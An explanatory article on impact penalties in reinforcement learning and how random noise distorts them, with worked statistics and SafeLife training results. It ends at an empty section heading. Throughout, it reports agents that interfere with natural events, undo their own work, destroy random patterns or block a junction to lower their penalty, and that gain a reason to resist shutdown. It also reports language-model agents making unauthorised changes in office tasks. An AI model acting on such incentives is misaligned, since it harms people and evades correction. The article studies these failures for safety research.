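# Impact penalties in random environments: when background noise swamps the agent's own effect

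## What an impact penalty compares, and where chance enters

An impact penalty lowers an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and adjusts its rule for choosing actions (the policy) to collect more reward. Designers use the penalty because the reward usually covers only the task.

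An impact penalty measures how far the world has changed from a baseline. If only the agent changes the world, a baseline is easy to find. If weather, traffic or other people also change it, two runs differ even when the agent does nothing in either, so the measured impact includes random changes as well as the agent's own effect.

### Side effects and the penalised reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the direct path. If the reward counts only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and knocking it over doesn't reduce the reward. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and nobody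 can list everything in a large environment that it should leave alone.

Language-model agents make similar mistakes in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. The agent made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes followed deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

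An impact penalty is an attempt to discourage such changes without a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows the action and $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between those last two states into a number, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit.

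Plain distance between states makes a poor $d$, partly because it depends on how the designer encodes the state. A spinning fan is a constant environment under one encoding and a constantly changing one under another. Researchers mostly use measures of lost options instead. Relative reachability averages, over all possible states, how much harder each is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses attainable utility, which counts both gains and losses in how well the agent could do on a set of other goals.

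Krakovna and colleagues consider a room where only two vases can change, giving four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of those states permanently unreachable, which relative reachability scores as 0.5. If $\beta$ is 10, the agent loses 5 points on that step. Breaking the vase is then not worthwhile for a shortcut worth 2 points, but it is still worthwhile for a 50-point task that the agent cannot do otherwise. As intended, the agent avoids unnecessary damage but still causes damage that its task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

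### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but it penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. This gives the agent an incentive for interference, which means stopping natural events to lower its own penalty. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent's task had nothing to do with the sushi, and it could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt under both relative reachability and attainable utility.

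*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave a formal definition of interference. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the impact term remains. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores higher than doing nothing.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed an early version, which compares the world with one where the signal that should switch the AI on never arrives. The problem with this baseline is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off the conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The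 vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by breaking it. The agent is penalized only once for each action and receives no penalty for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the baseline for both reasons.

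A one-step comparison misses delayed effects, though. If the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later, in midair. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whatever the agent did on that step, so the penalty never counts the damage. The remedy is to compare two inaction rollouts. A rollout simulates what happens from a given state under a given policy. Here, one rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and the agent does nothing in either. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent lets go.

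Rollouts can remove an agent's incentive to undo its own work when the designer would want it to. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. The baseline then includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline that runs from the start and relying on the task reward to protect the results of the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent which keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. Speaking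 in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said that she found none of the existing baselines satisfying and that "doing nothing" is itself hard to define outside toy environments. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, for example, the car would crash.

### Where chance gets in

All of these examples assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result, as did much of the early code. The 2018 experiments estimated reachability with a rule that holds only in a deterministic environment. One test environment was not deterministic, and Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline there. The office benchmark avoids the problem because its scoring program replays the agent's own changes on the initial state, and nothing else in the simulated office moves.

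Elsewhere, luck enters first through the transition from one state to the next. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use a way of writing the transition that puts the luck in plain view:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Here $f$ is a fixed function, and $u_t$ is a random input, drawn anew at every step, that accounts for whatever the current state and action don't determine about the next state. This form can represent any Markov decision process, the standard kind of environment, in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

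The baseline comes from the same function, with "do nothing" in place of the action, and it needs its own random inputs, even though the word "baseline" suggests something fixed. Lindner and colleagues write both inaction baselines as probability distributions over states. A program that draws a single state from such a distribution and compares it with the actual outcome computes a sampled penalty, which depends on chance in both the outcome and the baseline. The simulator in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) has the same structure. It credits each agent in a firefighting team with the difference between the reward with that agent's suppression work and the reward without it. The fire needs a random draw in each branch, and unless the experimenter makes the draws the same, the fire itself behaves differently.

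The number of random draws that can make the two states differ depends on how long ago the states were last identical. The following counts are for step $t$ and assume independent draws.

| Baseline | Random steps behind the actual state | Random steps behind the baseline state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $t$ | 0 |
| Inaction | $t$ | $t$ |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts of $k$ steps | $1+k$ | $1+k$ |

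The stepwise baseline looks best here, but the rollouts it needs to capture delayed effects reintroduce chance. Doing nothing is also no longer guaranteed a penalty of zero, because the agent's real idle step and the simulated one get different random draws.

Other actors also introduce randomness. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that stays put in a room while a human walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. If the baseline is drawn independently, the vase is broken in exactly one of the actual run and the baseline 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In half of those cases the vase is broken in the actual run, so even a measure that counts only losses penalizes the idle agent in 9% of runs. Formally, the human is another part of $u_t$, but people are harder to simulate than falling objects, and a designer may have no good estimate of the 10% probability.

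Uncertainty also comes from what the agent does not know. It may see only part of the state, or rely on a learned model whose errors compound over a long rollout. This uncertainty is in the agent's estimate and would exist even in a deterministic world. It can lower the measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the probability of an event given that the AI is on with its probability given that the AI is off, and they note that the two will tend to be closer together if the AI predicts the event badly. They count this as an advantage because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. The advantage seems to depend on which events the agent predicts badly.

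### Random and chaotic systems

A chaotic system is deterministic, so unlike a random system it always develops the same way from exactly the same state, but it amplifies tiny differences until they are large. If a difference in air temperature doubles every hour, a millionth of a degree becomes a whole degree in about 20 hours. Kim and colleagues take their example from fiction, a planet whose three suns move chaotically and bring lethal heat or cold without warning. The suns' motion need not be random, but someone who simulates it several times from imperfect observations will get different results, and may not be able to tell whether taking shelter a day earlier would have helped.

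Random and chaotic systems distort an impact penalty in different ways. In a random world, even an idle agent gets a positive penalty. In a chaotic simulator started twice from exactly the same state, an idle agent gets a penalty of zero, but an agent that takes one step to the left may get an enormous one, because that step can lead to different weather than in the baseline. Outside simulators, the distinction is less clear, because nobody knows the starting state exactly and a chaotic process with a slightly uncertain start looks random to anyone trying to predict it.

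### The statistical terms, in one room

Suppose a room's temperature fluctuates by itself. At noon it is 19 °C on half of all days and 21 °C on the other half, and each day's temperature is independent of the others.

The expectation is the average of all the possible temperatures, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 20 °C. The variance is the expected squared distance from that average. Every day is 1 °C away from the average, so the variance is 1, in squared degrees. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 1 °C, and measures roughly how far a typical day is from the average.

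Someone who does not know the expectation can estimate it by averaging the readings from $n$ days. The standard deviation of this estimate, called the standard error, equals the standard deviation of a single reading divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many readings. Four days give a standard error of 0.5 °C, and a hundred days give 0.1 °C.

Bias is the difference between an estimate's expected value and the true value, and taking more readings does not reduce it. If a robot sits idle in the room, its true effect on the temperature is zero. Suppose its impact is scored as the absolute difference between today's noon temperature and that of an independently simulated day without the robot. The two temperatures agree half the time, giving a score of 0 °C, and otherwise differ by 2 °C, so the expected score is 1 °C. Without the absolute value, positive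 and negative differences would cancel and the expected score would be zero. But a penalty has to measure the size of the difference, and taking the absolute value before averaging turns random variation into bias. Averaging a hundred such comparisons gives a precise but wrong estimate of about 1 °C, with a standard error of 0.1 °C.

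## Calculating how much of a measured impact is noise

Suppose a delivery robot works beside a road junction. Its impact penalty compares the number of cars that cross the junction in an hour with the number that would have crossed had the robot done nothing. Without the robot, the hourly count averages 100 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. The robot makes an average of one driver an hour turn back, which lowers the mean by $\delta = 1$ and leaves the spread unchanged.

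A sampled penalty measures the gap between the actual count $X$ and one independently simulated baseline count $Y$. We assume for now that both counts are normally distributed.

### One pair of outcomes

The difference $D = Y - X$ has a mean of $\delta$. The errors in the two counts are independent, so their variances add even though one count is subtracted from the other. This gives a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation $s$ of 14.14, so the difference is noisier than either count alone. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) uses the same rule to compare runs of learning algorithms.

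If the robot has no effect, the bell curve of $D$ is centered on zero. Taking the absolute value folds the negative half onto the positive half, and the average of the folded curve is

$$E|D| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.128\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 10$ this is 11.28. That is the noise floor, the average impact measured when the agent has had no effect. A robot that stands idle all day appears to change the traffic by 11 cars an hour. *SafeLife*, a set of game-like test worlds, also has a noise floor. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that the randomly changing patterns in these worlds always show some apparent deviation, even if the agent never touches them.

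The exact floor depends on the shape of the distribution. Statisticians call the expected gap between two independent draws Gini's mean difference, and Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) list it for several shapes in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*. For a standard deviation of 10, their formulas give 11.55 if every value in a range is equally likely and 10.61 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. One standard deviation is therefore a fair first guess at the floor, but a bad one for rare events. If a passerby knocks over a vase on one day in a thousand, the standard deviation is about 0.032 vases but the floor is 0.002.

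For a robot that does have an effect, the curve is off-center before the folding. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give the mean in that case:

$$E|D| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-\delta^2/2s^2} + \delta\left[1 - 2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. For $\delta = 1$ the two terms are 11.256 and 0.056, which add up to 11.31. The robot's real effect has raised its score from 11.28 to 11.31. Even an effect of 10, a tenth of all the traffic, raises the score only to 13.99.

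The increase is so small because a shift of one car widens the gap in slightly more than half of the possible pairs and narrows it in the rest, so the changes nearly cancel. For effects that are small compared with the noise, the increase is roughly $\delta^2/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, or 0.028 here. The noise barely changes the score for much larger effects. An effect of 50 gives a score of 50.00, because the baseline count is then almost always the higher of the two and taking the absolute value changes almost nothing. The absolute difference is therefore not simply the true effect plus 11.28.

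Measures that count only losses, such as the relative reachability of Krakovna and colleagues, replace the absolute value with $\max(D, 0)$. This halves the floor to 5.64, and the robot's effect raises the score more visibly, to 6.16. But if the robot attracted one extra car an hour, the score would fall to 5.16. In a deterministic world, a gain and no change both score zero, but with noise the robot can get a lower penalty than an idle robot by increasing traffic.

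### Squared differences

Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value makes the arithmetic simpler. The expected square of any variable is its variance plus the square of its mean, so

$$E[D^2] = 2\sigma^2 + \delta^2$$

The expected score is $2\sigma^2+\delta^2$, where $2\sigma^2$ comes from noise and $\delta^2$ from the robot's effect. This formula requires a finite variance but not a bell curve. The expected score is 200 for an idle robot and 201 for the working robot. Noise therefore makes up $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+\delta^2)$, or 99.5%, of the working robot's expected score. That share would fall to one half if the effect reached 14.14 cars.

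| True effect (cars per hour) | Expected absolute difference | Expected squared difference | Noise share of the squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.28 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | 11.31 | 201 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 13.99 | 300 | 67% |
| 30 | 30.17 | 1,100 | 18% |
| 50 | 50.00 | 2,700 | 7% |

If the two counts have different standard deviations, $2\sigma^2$ becomes the sum of their variances. The drawback of squaring is that the penalty is no longer proportional to the effect. An effect of 50 cars is penalized 2,500 times as much as an effect of one car, when the designer may have wanted 50 times as much.

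### Averaging before taking the absolute value

The obvious remedy is more simulation, but as in the room with the fluctuating temperature, it only helps if the averaging comes first. Suppose the designer simulates $n$ hours with the robot's action and $n$ hours without it, averages each set, and only then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. Each average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the floor becomes

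$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

With 100 runs in each set (or arm), an idle robot scores 1.13 on average instead of 11.28, which is still more than the working robot's true effect. The working robot scores 1.40, which overstates its effect by 40%. The noise floor shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so getting it down to 0.1 takes about 12,700 runs per arm.

If the designer squares the difference between the two averages instead of taking its absolute value, the result has a bias of $2\sigma^2/n$, which is 2 with 100 runs. The designer can estimate this bias from the spread of the runs and subtract it.

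Absolute values have no such easy correction. In *Testing composite hypotheses, Hermite polynomials and optimal estimation of a nonsmooth functional*, Cai and Low (2011) studied how to estimate the average absolute size of many true values, each measured once with normal noise. They proved that the best achievable worst-case mean squared error shrinks only in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of values. Going from a thousand values to a million roughly halves this error, whereas it would cut the error for an ordinary average of signed values a thousandfold. Cai and Low trace the difficulty to the kink in the absolute value function at zero.

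Cai and Low's result is a problem for attainable utility, which averages absolute changes over a set of other goals, because using more goals mostly won't average the noise away. If all the goals are scored on the same pair of sampled outcomes, their errors don't even have the independence that Cai and Low's quantities had.

### How many runs it takes to see the effect

A designer may also want to know whether the robot has any effect at all. The signed difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A common rule of thumb accepts an effect as real when the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. Setting the robot's shift equal to two standard errors gives

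$$\delta = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 800$$

So the designer needs 800 pairs of runs, or 1,600 simulated hours, to examine one action at one moment. A penalty that did this at every step of a thousand-step episode would need 1.6 million simulated hours. Using the same random draws in both simulations can greatly reduce the number of runs. With independent draws, the designer can't avoid running this many, and halving the effect quadruples the number.

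Climate scientists have the same problem, since their simulators are chaotic and the effects they look for are often smaller than the normal variation in the weather. In *Atmospheric impacts of Arctic sea-ice loss, 1979–2009* (2013), Screen, Deser and colleagues ran two models of the atmosphere, each with average sea ice and with the ice reduced by the observed trend. They simulated 100 years per arm in one model and 60 in the other, and treated each year as an independent run. Their formula for the minimum number of runs is the one above, with the exact statistical cutoff in place of 2. Close to the lost ice, five or fewer runs were enough to detect the warming near the surface. Farther away it took about 30 to 50, which corresponds to an effect of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The robot's effect is 0.1 standard deviations, so 100 runs per arm would usually be too few to detect it.

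Even 800 pairs are fewer than a careful designer would want, because if the true shift is exactly two standard errors, the estimate falls short of the cutoff about half the time and the designer misses the effect. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 pairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, applies the same 80% standard to training runs. With a standard deviation between runs of about 5 percentage points, confirming a gain of 5 points between two training setups takes 16 runs of each, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Someone who wants to show that a penalty changes a trained agent's behavior needs these repeated training runs in addition to the simulations inside the penalty.

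Small samples also produce false positives. Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with five training runs each. Two standard tests both showed a significant difference, although the algorithms performed equally well. At the usual threshold, this happens in about one comparison out of 20. An impact measure that tracks 100 separate quantities would therefore typically flag about five of them when the agent is idle, unless the designer sets a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

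All these numbers assume that the designer averages the signed differences before removing the sign. A learning agent that receives sampled penalties needs far more samples, because the sign has already been removed from each one. A single absolute difference has a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the robot's effect moves its mean by 0.028. Even if the floor were known exactly, it would take about 370,000 penalties for that change to equal two standard errors, or about 320,000 with squared differences.

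### When every action has the same floor

A noise floor does the least harm when it is the same for everything the agent can do. With a squared penalty, the floor then subtracts 200 points per step times $\beta$, the weight of the penalty, from every policy's score. If episodes have a fixed length, every policy loses the same total, so their ranking doesn't change.

This doesn't quite carry over to absolute differences. A larger effect still gets a higher expected penalty, but the penalty no longer has the intended size relative to the task reward. If $\beta$ is 1, the designer means the robot to lose one point for turning back one driver. It actually loses 0.03 points, so it will turn back a driver for almost any gain on its task. The designer could raise $\beta$ to 35 to restore the one-point penalty, but the robot would then lose about 95 points for turning back ten drivers, instead of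 10.

A constant floor also slows learning, even when it doesn't change the ranking. The expected scores are 200 and 201, but the agent observes only single scores, which have a standard deviation of about 283. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) explain in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that common learning methods credit an action with everything that happens after it. This is right on average, but the variance is high, so the agent needs a lot of experience to separate skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays soccer badly but wins because a new teammate turns out to be excellent, and the method reinforces everything she did. Subtracting the expected result doesn't fix this, since nobody knew beforehand how good the teammate was. Similarly, a learning algorithm can subtract the average floor of 200 from the robot's scores, but not the luck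 of a particular hour.

The ranking does change once the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, because the floor adds 200 to the penalty for every hour. Suppose the robot can do a job carefully in ten hours without turning anyone back, or finish it in five hours by a shortcut that turns back 30 drivers in one of those hours. The penalty is 10 × 200 = 2,000 for the careful job and 5 × 200 + 900 = 1,900 for the shortcut, so it favors the shortcut.

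If the floor is larger than what the robot earns, and the episode's end stops both reward and penalty, the robot does best to end the episode as soon as it can, or never start. For example, a robot that earns 10 points an hour and has a $\beta$ of 0.1 loses 20 points an hour to the floor, so each hour of work leaves it 10 points worse off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for an idealized agent that knows its environment perfectly and for which ending is worth zero. If all its rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence, provided some alternative has positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward turns the first agent into the second.

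A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the length of the episode or by continuing to add the floor to the penalty after an early end. Subtracting the floor from the penalty also works if the estimate of the floor is good. Subtracting too much rewards the robot for every idle hour, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

### When the floor depends on the action

More often, noise varies between places and activities, and the floor can then reverse the ranking even when episode length is fixed. Suppose the robot can reach its customer by a quiet side street or by the main road. On the side street, the hourly count has a standard deviation of 2, and the robot turns back three drivers an hour. On the main road, the standard deviation is 10, but the robot can use a footbridge and affects nobody. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the imagined idle robot stands wherever the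 real one is, so both counts in each comparison come from the same street.

| Route | $\sigma$ | True effect | Expected squared difference | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 2 | 3 | 2 × 4 + 9 = 17 | 3.42 |
| Main road with footbridge | 10 | 0 | 2 × 100 + 0 = 200 | 11.28 |

The harmless route gets a penalty almost 12 times as large as the harmful one. With the squared penalty, the robot would prefer the side street until it turned back about 14 drivers an hour there. More training doesn't correct this, because the expected scores the agent learns are themselves wrong. Averaging enough runs before squaring does correct it. In this example, the side street has the higher expected penalty with 22 or more runs per arm.

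Stuart Armstrong pointed out the underlying problem in a footnote to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post about agents that build a second agent to do their work. The first agent can then take the "do nothing" action forever. In a deterministic world, its actual state always matches the stepwise baseline, so its penalty is zero. In a non-deterministic world, Armstrong wrote, the penalty becomes a mix of an impact penalty and a measure of the environment's randomness. The idle robot's score of 200 at the junction comes entirely from randomness and equals twice the variance of the traffic.

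An agent that minimizes such a score has a reason to make its surroundings less random. Suppose the robot can permanently block the junction. In the hour when it does so, the count drops from about 100 to zero, and the expected squared penalty is 10,000 + 100 = 10,100. After that, the junction is also blocked in the stepwise baseline, so both counts and the penalty are zero. An idle robot incurs an expected penalty of 200 every hour. If the penalty uses no rollouts and later hours count as much as earlier ones, blocking the junction gives a lower total penalty over any period longer than 50 hours. With absolute differences, the total is lower from the ninth hour. The stepwise baseline was supposed to rule out this kind of interference, and Krakovna and colleagues did not find any with that baseline in their deterministic sushi world.

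The floor can also differ between acting and doing nothing, as in a chaotic simulator that starts both branches from the same state. If any movement by the robot changes the traffic as much as an independent draw would, every action has a floor of 200, while doing nothing has a floor of zero. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty in such an environment either stops the agent from acting or restrains it too weakly. At the junction, for example, the designer has to set $\beta$ below 0.01 to let the robot do a harmless one-hour job worth 2 points, and at that weight turning back ten drivers adds less than one point to the penalty.

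## What noise did to agents trained with a penalty

Few researchers have trained an agent with an impact penalty in a world that also changes at random. Most of the evidence comes from SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, released in 2019 and describe in *SafeLife 1.0*. The agents were small neural networks that learned from scratch, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current system could do. But some of the failures follow from how the penalty works, so a more capable agent would have the same incentives.

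### The SafeLife board

The board is a grid of cells, 26 by 26 in the test levels, that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead, and all cells update at once. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns never change, some oscillate, and some grow chaotically after a tiny disturbance.

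The agent walks around the board and can create or remove live cells next to itself. In "append" tasks it earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue square. In "prune" tasks it earns one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns often stand in the way. They don't affect the reward and break easily, so a careless agent destroys them.

The randomness comes from one kind of cell, the spawner, which creates living neighbors at random. The new yellow cells then follow the ordinary rules, so the randomness spreads well beyond the spawner. If the agent walks through a yellow region, new patterns soon fill the gap, but if it destroys the spawners, the region changes for good. The append-still and prune-still tasks have no spawners, but their counterparts, append-spawn and prune-spawn, do, so comparing them can serve as a rough control experiment.

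### How SafeLife measures side effects

SafeLife scores an agent's side effects after the episode ends. If the episode lasted $t$ steps, the program does the following:

1. It runs the final board for another 1,000 steps without the agent and keeps every state.
2. It goes back to the initial board, runs it for $t$ steps without the agent, and keeps the next 1,000 states.
3. For each set of states, it calculates how often each square held a given type of cell. This is the cell density.
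4. It finds the earth mover's distance between the two density maps, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving density around. Moving a whole cell by one square costs 0.20, moving it by five squares costs 0.76, and no move costs more than 1. Adding or removing a cell costs 1.
5. It divides the result by the total density in the run without the agent.

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, give an example of a board with seven green cells in stable structures. An agent scores 0 if it leaves every green cell alone and 1 if it destroys them all. In the example, the agent places one live cell next to a structure, causing it to collapse, and the score is 4/7, or 0.57.

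The program takes its 1,000 states from one long run, although the aim is to describe everything that could have happened by that time. This works if a single run visits states in about the same proportions as many separate runs would. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that it does on these boards, because patterns either settle down or keep regrowing on time scales much shorter than 1,000 steps.

Two runs without the agent are identical if there are no spawners, so the distance between them is zero. Spawners raise that distance to about 10% of the average number of random cells, or 0.1 after the division. As with the averaged traffic counts, this floor shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 100,000 states from each run.

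The Partnership on AI opened a public leaderboard in October 2020, which Wainwright (2020) announced in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*. The Partnership's benchmark page, *SafeLife*, puts the floor for a perfect agent at up to about 0.03. *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, by Weights & Biases, which hosts the leaderboard, gives about 0.05. Both are probably below 0.1 because the leaderboard tests damage to green cells, most of which don't change at random. The leaderboard subtracts 200 points per unit of side effects, on a scale where a perfect agent gets close to 100, so a floor of 0.03 can lower a perfect agent's score by 6 points.

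### Training with a starting-state penalty

Wainwright and Eckersley kept this measure for testing, since an agent trained on it would only learn to pass the test. For training, they used a much simpler penalty with the starting-state baseline. The agent loses $\beta$ points whenever a cell changes from its starting value and gets them back if the cell returns to that value. The agent itself and its goal squares don't count. Wainwright and Eckersley didn't expect this penalty to work well on changing boards, but it needs no simulation.

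The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then played each of 100 test levels ten times. An episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the exit. These are the averages for the prune task.

| Task | $\beta$ | Share of task done | Steps | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prune-still | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | none present |
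| prune-still | 0.5 | 0.70 | 87 | 0.21 | none present |
| prune-still | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | none present |
| prune-still | 1.5 | 0.49 | 566 | 0.12 | none present |
| prune-spawn | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| prune-spawn | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| prune-spawn | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| prune-spawn | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the prune-spawn agent did no measurable lasting damage to the yellow patterns, since 0.09 is about the noise floor. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it did almost as much of its task but destroyed most of the yellow patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty gives the agent a reason to remove new cells, because removing them brings the board closer to its starting state. On an otherwise empty board, such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them produce cells.

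Damage to the green cells fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. The benchmark's safety score counts only green cells, so the agent that wrecked the yellow region gets a slightly better safety score than the one that left it alone.

At a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing and the yellow damage returned to its minimum. A designer who tried only the weights 0 and 1.5 would conclude that the penalty makes agents passive, and would miss that some weights between them produce destructive agents.

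On append-spawn, the share of the task done fell from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.39, 0.29 and then 0.03 at a weight of 1.5. Yellow damage stayed at the floor up to a weight of 1 and then rose to 0.27. It's not clear why these agents mostly left the spawners' patterns alone, but possibly it's because agents learn to remove cells in the prune task and not in the append task.

Each row in these results seems to come from a single trained agent. Small differences between neighboring weights may therefore be due to chance in training, though a jump from 0.09 to 0.91 probably isn't.

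### How much of this was noise

Some of the damage comes from the starting-state baseline and would have happened without any randomness. The agent gets its points back when a cell returns to its starting value, so if we ignore discounting, the total penalty for an episode is $\beta$ times the number of cells whose final value differs from their starting value. Suppose the spawners fill their region with about 60 yellow cells. With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent loses about 30 points early in the episode, as much as it would earn by removing 30 red cells. After that, the number of yellow cells fluctuates around 60, and the gains and losses average out to zero.

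The early loss comes from the baseline. The agent would also lose 30 points if the pattern grew exactly the same way every time, and it could regain them by destroying the pattern. This is the same interference as in the sushi world, where the agent took the dish off the belt.

The early loss also helps explain why the penalized prune agents stayed on the board for almost 1,000 steps. During training, an agent that reached the exit went straight to a new level, where it faced the same loss again. Wainwright and Eckersley conclude that the penalty discouraged agents from starting new episodes. The noise floor at the junction in the previous section gave the robot the opposite incentive, to end its episode early.

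The later fluctuations are noise. If the number of yellow cells rises by five in one step, the agent loses 2.5 points, which is more than it earns for removing two red cells. It can't tell from that one step whether its own action caused the increase. Wainwright and Eckersley write that the seeming randomness of the penalty drowns out the reward for the task.

Comparing tasks with and without spawners gives a rough idea of the combined effect of the baseline and the noise. At a penalty weight of 1, the agent completed 0.70 of the prune task without spawners and 0.29 with them. The 2019 experiments can't separate the two effects, because they included neither a board where yellow patterns grow predictably nor agents trained on the same board with a different baseline.

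The navigation task can't isolate the effect of randomness either. The agent only has to reach the exit, moving past oscillating green patterns and random yellow ones. A penalty weight of just 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7%, while damage to the green patterns went from 0.62 to 0.65. The green patterns also make the penalty fluctuate, because they keep departing from their starting state without any randomness.

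Changing only the baseline might not have saved the spawners. Suppose a square in the yellow region starts dead and is later alive 20% of the time if the agent leaves the spawners alone. If the agent destroys them, the square stays dead. The table gives the expected difference for that square under three comparisons.

| Compared with | Spawners left alone | Spawners destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.20 | 0 |
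| One sampled inaction outcome | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Average density without the agent | about 0 | 0.20 |

The second row uses the inaction baseline, but with a single independent draw. If the agent leaves the spawners alone, the square is alive in exactly one of the two runs 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If it destroys them, the two runs differ only when the square is alive in the baseline, which happens 20% of the time. So the agent still gets a lower penalty for destroying the spawners, this time because of noise, as when the robot blocked the junction. In the third row, the program averages each set of states before comparing them, as SafeLife's test measure does, and the incentive disappears.

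### Later runs on the same boards

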